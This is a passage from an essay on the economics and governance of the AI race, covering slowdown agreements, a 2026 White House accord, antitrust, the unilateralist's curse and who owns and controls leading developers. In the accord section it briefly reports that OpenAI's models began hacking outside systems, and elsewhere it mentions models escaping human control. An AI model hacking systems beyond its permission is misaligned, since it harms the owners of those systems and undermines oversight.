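The evaluators could still help with the rest of the plan by shortening the time a company can race in secret, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. To do this, the evaluators would have to tell rivals how fast the company was moving. METR's reports on Anthropic show how awkward this could be, since Anthropic removed details that it thought might speed up other developers. An evaluator could perhaps report a company's pace without revealing its methods.

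Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Gan's model supports this claim if all developers slow down equally, because only the differences between their arrival dates affect who wins. An equal slowdown therefore suits whoever is ahead.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. He agrees that commercial incentives are the problem but objects to letting the industry police itself. His argument is a fair reason to be suspicious of who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are a bad idea. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also like a remedy that preserves its lead.

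A slowdown that required the leader to give up its advantage would be a better test of the leader's sincerity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits while its rival catches up, and then both match the pace of safety research. If Anthropic accepted a rule like that, commercial self-interest would be a much weaker explanation for its support of a slowdown.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily towards them. He wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The race models suggest that a requirement may matter more than willingness, since a company that is willing to wait can lose its market to one that isn't.

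### The White House Accord

The US government responded on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

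The Accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no penalties, doesn't require the companies to publish their audits, and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. It mentions that laws might follow.

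Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race. Each developer still gains as much by arriving a month earlier, so its hurdle stays at 8.3%. Making the four layers law wouldn't change that unless the law also limited speed.

Audits might still push companies to do more safety work. Gan calculates that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54% if every developer raised its safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, which the Accord doesn't require. Under a common rule with the same amount of safety research, the chance would be 4%.

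The improvement is smaller than it could be because the developers respond by racing faster. In the model, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. Gan's developers ignore sales during the race, but a real company needs customers to pay for its computing power and wouldn't do this. The 54% therefore probably exaggerates how much of the safety gain real developers would lose. Even so, a fall from 75% to 54% would be a very large improvement from a one-page agreement.

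Amodei called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord's effect depends on what the auditors find and whether anyone acts on it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

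### When slowing down looks like a cartel

If three AI developers agree to improve their models more slowly, a court could treat them as a cartel, as if they were bakeries that had agreed to bake less bread at their customers' expense.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. If public statements are their only evidence, the subscribers may well struggle to win, because US courts generally require proof of an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about the talks between companies that a slowdown would require.

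These customers went to court over caution, though we would expect self-interested customers to refuse to pay for it. A slowdown might not even hurt them. Gan points out that a common rule would move computing power from research to serving customers. Subscribers might get faster answers and higher usage limits from today's models, but would wait longer for better ones. His model doesn't include prices, so he doesn't claim that customers would be better off overall.

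Companies could ask for an exemption from antitrust law, but they might use it to make more money. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. He is right about many precautions, since a company can test its own models without a rival's permission. But a joint limit on the speed of AI development works only if competitors agree to it or a government imposes it.

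Gan suggests separating agreements about research speed and safety from agreements about prices and output. That would rule out the most obvious abuses, but a limit on research also limits how good the product is. A government could avoid much of the difficulty by setting the limit itself, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement. But it would then have to decide what speed is too fast, and the companies it was slowing down would have most of the relevant information.

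### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also made exceptions for competition in their own safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the company might similarly lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small.

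That reasoning can be correct for one company, but it could lead developers to lower their standards together, as Stelling and colleagues warned. If five developers each dropped a safeguard and each added one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, together they would add about five points.

Although a company can use a promise that depends on its rivals as an excuse to end a slowdown, such a promise can also help sustain one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can stay careful because each will start racing again if the other cheats. If one company promised to stay careful whatever happened, its rival could race without fear of a response.

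The effect of a conditional promise depends heavily on what the companies are already doing. A promise to slow down if competitors do can begin a slowdown, provided that somebody checks compliance, while a promise to lower safeguards if competitors lower theirs can at best preserve the safeguards that already exist. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual third kind of promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first and start helping it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, presumably because a company that kept this promise would give up the race entirely.

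Conditional promises can also fail if a company wrongly suspects its rival of cheating and speeds up, which gives the rival a real reason to do the same. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model never make this mistake, because they see each other's progress perfectly, though sometimes after a delay. Real developers have to judge from product launches, rumors and whatever evaluators may tell them, so a promise to slow down together would need a way to settle disputes before either side sped up again.

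## When developers disagree about the risk

Suppose five developers can each release the same dangerous model, and each would do so only if it put the chance of catastrophe below 2%. Four of them put the chance at 20% and the fifth puts it at 1%. The fifth developer releases the model, even though the average estimate is 16%, well above the 2% threshold.

This example includes no rewards for speed. All five developers could care deeply about the public and disagree only about the size of the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. Company leaders' published estimates do differ widely, so the industry's average level of worry may be a poor guide to what the industry will do.

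### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group will take harmful steps too often if any member can take a step alone and each acts on their own judgment of whether it would be good for everyone. They named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

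Suppose a step is in fact too dangerous, and each of *N* developers has a chance *q* of wrongly judging it safe. Then:

**Chance that at least one takes the step = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

If *q* is 10%, a single developer has a 10% chance of taking the step. With five developers, the chance that at least one takes it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%.

The formula assumes that any developer can take the step alone, that all are equally likely to misjudge it, that their mistakes are independent, and that nobody is put off by the others' reluctance. Unequal judgment raises the risk. If four developers each have a 2.5% chance of misjudging the step and the fifth has a 40% chance, the average is still 10%, but the chance that somebody takes the step rises to 46%.

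Independence is the least realistic assumption, because developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. If all five relied on one test and drew the same conclusion from it, the chance would fall back to 10%, but all five would make the mistake together.

Developers do much better if they gather evidence separately and then share it. For five developers whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the results are:

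| How the five decide | Chance that the dangerous step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgment | 41% |
| One of them decides for all | 10% |
| They hold a majority vote | 0.9% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 0.2% |

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the second rule with the example of letting the tallest person decide. They don't recommend this, but it does remove the curse. Voting and averaging work better because one developer's mistake rarely outweighs four sound judgments, though neither helps when all five developers make the same mistake.

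A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking why nobody else has released such a model. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the only person able to act should do so whenever the benefits seem to exceed the harm. If four people could each act, they should do so only when the net benefit looks larger than the typical error in their estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues from similar reasoning that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, so it isn't a flaw in collective action as such. That seems correct, but founders who have bet their careers on their own judgment may be reluctant to doubt it.

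The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because one developer's mistake can block a good plan. If five developers are considering a worthwhile joint slowdown and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses.

The main objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support more conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. The historical argument is also weaker for extinction,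 because however many unilateral gambles have paid off, nobody would be alive to record one that killed everyone.

### Who becomes a developer

A vote among developers would exclude everyone who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that people who judged a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who did is skewed towards going ahead.

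Suppose 100 people have the talent to run an AI company. Half of them put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and half at 3%, so the average estimate is 16.5%. If 5 of the more worried people and 25 of the others go into the business, the average estimate among those 30 is 7.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Resignations can have the same effect, because a researcher who quits over safety leaves behind colleagues who are, on average, less worried. Financial pressure may also have this effect. A company that holds back a model for a year earns less from it and has less to spend on the next one, so it may lose investors and customers to a company that saw no reason to wait.

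But people worried about the risk founded several of the leading AI developers, and others, such as Paul Christiano, joined later. This is good evidence that optimists aren't the only people building AI. Anthropic's reputation for caution hasn't put investors off either. However, Anthropic has kept up with its rivals, so we can't infer from its success how investors would treat a company that fell a year behind for the sake of safety.

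The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an older example of someone who worked on a technology he feared. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 he realized that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He thought the discovery a threat to mankind and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

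So selection may more strongly favor people who think their own participation reduces the danger than people who think the danger is small to begin with. That is better than selecting for indifference, but much then depends on whether their participation does reduce the danger.

### When "someone worse will" is a good reason

A company may argue that if it doesn't build a dangerous model, somebody less careful will. Suppose the company's model would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and its rival's model a 10% risk:

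| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful company goes ahead and the rival drops out | 5% |
| The careful company stands aside and the rival certainly goes ahead | 10% |
| The careful company stands aside and the rival has a 40% chance of going ahead | 4% |
| Both go ahead, with independent risks | 14.5% |

The argument works in the first two rows, where the careful company replaces a rival that would otherwise have acted. It fails in the third row because the rival probably wouldn't have acted, and in the fourth because the careful company adds its own risk to the rival's. If going ahead does stop the rival, it lowers the risk when:

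**Own risk < chance that the rival would otherwise act × rival's risk**

In the example, the rival must be more than 50% likely to act.

The last row seems closest to what has happened so far. Distrust of existing developers helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but none of the earlier companies dropped out when a new one appeared. A newcomer can still reduce the risk in other ways, for example by doing safety research that its rivals adopt. But it has to remove more risk than it adds, and showing that its models are safer than everyone else's isn't enough to prove that it does.

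The argument can also lead two companies to go ahead when both were willing to hold back, because each expects the other to go ahead. Each can then point to the other as proof that it was right. And if five developers each believe that the other four are less careful, at least four of them are wrong.

Politicians have used the same reasoning to defend arms sales. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, who opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016 on the grounds that other Western countries with fewer scruples would rapidly fill the gap. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison over the collapse of Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

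Customers can reason this way too. AI Impacts imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. He believes relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, which he cares about. But if he expects other people to use them enough to cause a disaster anyway, refusing would cost him $9,900 without preventing it.

### Experiments on the excuse

Falk and colleagues ran the mouse experiment mentioned earlier, in which students could take €10 or save a mouse. Some students decided alone about one mouse, while others were in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one student took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, but the students learned this only afterwards.

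Of the 124 students who decided alone, 46% took the money, compared with 58.6% of the 128 who decided in groups. Every mouse in the group version died.

Much of that damage comes from the rule that one student taking the money is enough to kill a group's mice. If 46% of the students in groups had taken the money, more than 99% of groups would still have lost their mice. But killing eight mice is worse than killing one, and Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of students would have done it for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. At that rate, about 53% of groups of eight would have lost their mice if each student had ignored what the others might do. If that estimate is right, the students' expectations about one another account for the rest of the losses.

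Those expectations were strongly linked to what students did. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 17 students expected nobody else in their group to take the money, and only one of them took it. Among students who were certain that somebody else would take it, about 18% still refused.

The researchers found the same pattern when students could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of the students who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice canceled everyone's donation, 58.3% kept it. When the groups learned the result and chose again, that share rose to about 71%, while it hardly changed among students who decided alone. AI developers face a similar choice with each new model, so they may also find the excuse more convincing over time.

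Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested whether such behavior comes from the least scrupulous people or from the excuse itself. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade canceled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In two of the markets, each person could trade only a limited amount, so refusing to trade reduced the harm. In those markets, 16% and 32% of participants tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains, compared with 83% when any trader could serve the whole market.

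The researchers then formed markets entirely from people with moderate scruples and found just as much harmful trading. Participants still considered the trades inappropriate, to about the same degree in every type of market. If AI companies behave similarly, replacing the least worried chief executive with an average one might help less than the selection argument suggests.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether people were more likely to take a selfish action when somebody else could take it if they declined. An earlier version from 2017 reported that people didn't use that as an excuse when a social norm condemned the action, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no such norm existed. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

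These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ziegler and colleagues, whose participants broke a norm they still recognized. A norm may restrain people when one other person might replace them, but less so in a market full of willing replacements. AI developers don't yet have a clear norm to break, because they haven't agreed on how much risk is too much.

When one person declines to do something harmful, someone else sometimes does it instead. Holzmann (2026) ran an experiment on carbon emissions in which another consumer could take up whatever a participant declined to consume. Total harm rose, apparently because others did take it up rather than because participants expected them to. A developer holding back a model therefore needs to know how soon someone else would build it.

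### How much time restraint buys

Downloadable models help estimate this. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months in early December. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability.

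These figures suggest that closed developers would delay a dangerous type of model by three to ten months if they all held it back. One company acting alone would usually cause a shorter delay, because its nearest closed rival might release something similar within weeks.

A few months of early access can still help defenders. Suppose they need six months to fix the software flaws that a new model can exploit. If the developer gives them early access and a downloadable model with the same ability appears four months later, attackers have two months to exploit the remaining flaws instead of six. Anthropic gave defenders this kind of head start in April by restricting Mythos Preview.

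Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by late October, a model called GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This suggests that Anthropic was right to treat its head start as temporary, though it doesn't mean that GLM 5.3 matched Mythos.

Delay helps less against a model that might escape human control. Defenders can't fix that problem in four months, so the delay is useful only if somebody makes real progress on safety research before the next company builds a comparable model.

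Restraint may delay followers for longer than the lag suggests. Followers can learn from a leader's released models, for example by training on their answers, so they might take longer to match a model that the leader never released. The lead could also grow for other reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area that closed developers could dominate, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with a longer lead could wait longer before "someone else will do it" came true.

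## Who owns and who controls the developers

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, more than the seven founders combined, but its shares carry no vote. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster that bankrupted the company, Amazon would lose more money than the founders without having had a say in the company's decisions. We therefore need to know who controls a developer as well as who would bear its losses.

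If a $1.1 trillion developer collapses, its owners lose $1.1 trillion in total, however many there are, and a manager who acted faithfully for all of them would take the whole loss into account. But an investor with $11,000 of shares owns one part in 100 million of the company, and has little reason to spend a weekend reading about the safety of its models. If no owner watches the managers, the company's caution depends on what the managers themselves want.

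The leading AI developers don't quite fit that picture, because a small group has formal control of each one:

| Company | Who has control | Votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with a trust that elects most directors | 50.1% of general votes | 12.6% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the whole board | About 26% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% |
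| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% | About 12% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% | About 42% |

Anthropic's figures date from its listing. The others are approximate figures for 2025, before SpaceX went public.

Founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

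### How Anthropic chooses its directors

Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes but can't choose a majority of the board. Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in a general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders vote through a single special share that pays them nothing, and any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

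The trust is more unusual because its trustees are "financially disinterested", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trustee would lose no more in a catastrophe than a customer would, but she also has no shares that would gain from a risky release. The founder in the earlier example had to weigh her own life against a $200 million gain. Without such a gain, even a little concern for herself or for strangers could be enough to make a trustee refuse the release.

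Trustees can't refuse a release directly, though. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. Two of those directors, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

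The trust has also been slow to use its power. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, so its directors held only half of the filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Existing trustees choose new ones, and Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that governs them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees include a former chair of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

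As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also consider the people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The duty therefore does little to stop directors from being careless.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. When the company reorganized in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured a condition that directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security issues, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A safety committee at the nonprofit foundation can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Only the foundation can appoint the company's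 directors, but it isn't the only one that can fire them, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan.

Suppose six months of testing would cost a developer $5 billion in sales. Anthropic's directors could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore its effect on shareholders. This restriction only helps if OpenAI's directors treat the decision as a question of safety. They could easily describe a choice about how much computing power to buy, or how fast to automate research, as ordinary business.

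The foundation's oversight also depends largely on whether it is really separate from the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to oversee themselves. Paul Christiano is one of the two who don't.

The foundation has a large financial stake too. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI's shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Under an arrangement described in Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, the foundation gets extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This reward favors gambling, because it pays nothing whether OpenAI grows steadily to eight times its value or collapses.

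The formal powers of OpenAI's nonprofit board did not hold the one time they were seriously tested. In November 2023, the board, which also had full control on paper then, fired Sam Altman. He returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

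Those employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. Many also admired him and thought the board had handled the firing badly, so we can't tell how much the money mattered. The board had accused him of a lack of candor but hadn't pointed to a specific danger. Staff might respond differently to a board that stopped a plainly dangerous model. But any board that wants to stop a release needs enough staff to stay, even if the charter gives it the power to act.

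### When controllers own only a small part

A person who controls a company but owns little of it pays little of what her decisions cost. Suppose she wants something that is worth *B* to her personally, and she owns a fraction *α* of the shares. She'll go ahead as long as the cost to the company is less than:

**Largest cost she will accept = B / α**

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) analyze this problem in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* and warn that it grows faster and faster as the controller's stake shrinks. For something worth $1 billion to the people in control, the limits would be:

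| Controllers' share of the company | Cost to the company they would accept |
|---|---|
| 42%, like Musk at SpaceX | $2.4 billion |
| 12.6%, like Anthropic's founders | $7.9 billion |
| 2.5%, if Anthropic's founders gave away 80% of their shares | $40 billion |
| 0.25%, if they gave away 98% | $400 billion |

The last row is possible because each founder can keep a say over the special share while holding only 2% of the shares they had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

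Economists usually treat this gap between votes and ownership as a defect, because the controller may spend other people's money on a private jet or a job for a relative. The gap looks better if the controller wants to act ethically. Founders who would give up $1 billion of their own money to make a model safer could have the company spend $7.9 billion on it, because the other shareholders would bear the rest. But if the founders badly want to be the first to build superintelligence, they can take risks that cost the other shareholders just as much.

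Founder control weakens the profit motive and gives more weight to everything else the founders care about. It may make a developer more or less careful than its shareholders would like. The unilateralist's curse makes this variation worrying, because a very careful founder at one company doesn't offset the risk from a reckless one at another.

### Would ordinary shareholders accept less profit?

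Founder control is harder to defend if ordinary shareholders care about more than money, as Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue they do in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Many people pay extra for greener cars or fairly traded coffee, and they presumably keep those concerns when they buy shares.

The economist Milton Friedman thought companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales reply that some harms are much cheaper to prevent than to repair. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines that killers use in mass shootings. A shareholder who worries about shootings would probably do more good by having Walmart stop selling the magazines than by giving her share of the profit to a gun-control campaign. The same is surely true of an AI model that could help somebody build a bioweapon.

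Suppose a developer has a million shareholders with equal stakes. Releasing a model would make the company worth $10 billion more but do $50 billion of expected harm to strangers. Each shareholder cares about a dollar of somebody else's money one-millionth as much as a dollar of her own. If she thinks of her vote as deciding the matter, she weighs:

- a gain of $10,000 for herself
- a gain of $10 billion for the other shareholders, which matters to her as much as $10,000
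- a loss of $50 billion for strangers, which matters to her as much as $50,000

She votes against the release. A single owner with the same conscience would release the model, because he would weigh a $10 billion gain against the same $50,000. Spreading the ownership makes people more careful in this case, because each has less money at stake.

Suppose a buyer who plans to release the model offers each shareholder $5,000 more than her shares are worth. One shareholder among a million can't stop the takeover alone, so refusing would cost her $5,000 and protect nobody. If everyone reasons this way, the buyer gets the company and releases the model, although every shareholder would have voted against the release. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". The subscribers who wouldn't pay $24 for a safety program were in the same position.

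Managers can cause the same drift without a takeover if they believe the law requires them to maximize the share price. Hart and Zingales propose that managers ask shareholders to vote on such questions instead.

Nobody can take over Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX while their founders object. Once the special share held by Anthropic's founders is gone, its directors will serve overlapping three-year terms, which will slow down anyone trying to replace the board. But founder control also means that Anthropic's ordinary shareholders couldn't make the company more cautious even if most of them wanted to. Anthropic warned buyers of those shares that they generally can't affect any shareholder vote.

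The drift can still happen when a company needs money. An investor who thinks a developer is reckless can refuse to buy its shares, but someone else will buy them at nearly the same price. Anthropic's contracts, mostly for computing power, require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. A company with bills that large has to keep its investors or its customers happy, regardless of who holds the votes.

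It's also uncertain how ordinary shareholders would vote. More than a third of the votes at Apple's 2024 annual meeting supported a request for a report on how the company uses AI. That shows some concern, but a report costs almost nothing, and shareholders would find it much harder to vote to give up $10 billion.

### Investors who own a little of everything

Some shareholders have a financial reason to care about harm to others. An index fund owns shares in almost every listed company, so when one company damages the rest, the fund bears part of the loss. Investors call such a shareholder a universal owner. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the law professor Madison Condon argues that a large fund manager could gain by making oil companies cut their emissions, because the rest of its portfolio might gain more than its oil shares lost.

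To apply this to AI, consider a fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including the $1.1 trillion developer. Suppose the $5 trillion disaster makes the developer's shares worthless, and $2 trillion of the harm falls on other listed companies, which receive no compensation. The fund then loses $31 billion, of which only $11 billion comes from its shares in the developer.

The fund would also pay 1% of whatever the developer spent on safety, so it would want the developer to keep spending until another dollar prevented less than about $1.60 of harm. A founder with all her money in the company would want spending to stop when another dollar prevented less than $4.50 of harm. In this example, the diversified fund counts 62% of the harm and the founder counts 22%, although the founder's fortune depends far more on the company.

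Diversified investors would also care less about who wins the race. If the same funds owned equal proportions of all three developers in Gan's model, they would receive the same share of the prize whichever company won, so they would have no financial reason to let one company take risks to beat another.

But a fund manager and its clients have different incentives. A manager that charges 0.05% a year and saves its clients $31 billion earns about $15 million more a year, which is small compared with the trouble it might cause itself. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. A fund manager that pressed several AI developers to slow down could expect a similar lawsuit.

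Roberto Tallarita adds other objections in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023). Much of the damage from climate change will fall on people and places outside the stock market, so even a perfectly diversified investor ignores it. Asset managers also run many funds with different holdings, and a sacrifice that helps one fund may hurt another. Both points apply to AI. For example, share prices might hardly move if a disaster killed a million people in poor countries.

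These investors have a mixed record. In 2021, the big index fund managers helped a small fund with about 0.02% of Exxon's shares win three seats on the company's board. But the fund argued mainly that Exxon was harming its own long-term profits, so the managers' support doesn't show that they were protecting the rest of their portfolios.

Airlines provide a more direct test. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that ticket prices were 3% to 7% higher because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reexamined the evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* and disagreed. If common ownership does soften competition, it harms airline passengers but could benefit the public by easing a race between AI developers.

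For now, universal owners can't outvote the founders who control most of the leading developers, and their advantage disappears in an extinction.

### Amazon and Google as part-owners of a rival

Amazon and Google sell their own AI models, so their stakes in Anthropic might make them compete with it less fiercely. If Google won a $500 billion market that would otherwise go to Anthropic, its 13.4% stake in Anthropic would be worth $67 billion less, so Google's net gain would be $433 billion.

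Google's stake in Anthropic reduces what Google would gain from beating Anthropic by 13%, but doesn't reduce what it would gain from beating OpenAI. The stake also doesn't make Anthropic compete less aggressively, because it affects only the incentives of the company that owns the shares. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, explain that a stake without control changes how its owner competes, while control could also change how the other company competes. Google has no vote at Anthropic, so it would have to influence the company in some other way.

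Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, and Lichtenberg reports that those sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The arrangement lets them see some of Anthropic's prices and terms. Anthropic also warned investors that cloud companies might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. A supplier could slow Anthropic faster by cutting off computing power than shareholders could by any vote.

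These companies currently have more reason to speed Anthropic up. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The chipmaker AMD had earlier agreed to invest in stages as Anthropic installed its chips. A supplier like this earns money from both its chip sales and its shares, so a slowdown would reduce its earnings from both. As Zinner cautions, such contracts don't prove that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

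### Bank chief executives before 2008

We can test whether large personal stakes make executives careful by looking at the financial crisis. For nearly 100 US banks, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared the chief executive's pay and shareholdings at the end of 2006 with the bank's performance from July 2007 to the end of 2008.

The average bank chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price came through the financial crisis better, and some evidence that they did worse. These findings do not support the idea that a large stake makes people careful.

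The chief executives mostly didn't sell before the crash, and lost about $30 million each on average. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the executives hadn't seen the danger coming. If so, owning a stake can't make an executive avoid a risk he doesn't believe exists.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken out of their companies since 2000. The Bear Stearns team had received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. This was more than their shares had been worth in 2000, so they came out well ahead even after losing everything they still held. Executives who can cash out early have a reason to chase quick profits and leave the long-term risk to others.

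Both explanations could be true. Bebchuk and colleagues examined only two firms, both among the most spectacular failures. The larger study compares many banks but can't rule out that riskier banks gave their chief executives more shares.

Anthropic's founders look more like the bankers who held on to their shares, since each kept far more stock than the $280 million they sold at the listing. But $280 million is enough to live in luxury for life, so losing the rest would hurt their ambitions more than their standard of living.

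The evidence from banks counts against the idea that a developer's stake will protect the public. Shares are supposed to make an executive look after shareholders, but large stakes at the banks don't seem to have protected even the shareholders.

### Paying staff in shares

AI companies pay much of their staff, including people who judge whether a model is safe to release, partly in shares. If an evaluator has $5 million of shares and recommends a delay that lowers the company's value by 2%, she loses $100,000. She may be honest enough to recommend it anyway, but evaluators will face many close decisions, and it would be surprising if the money never affected one.

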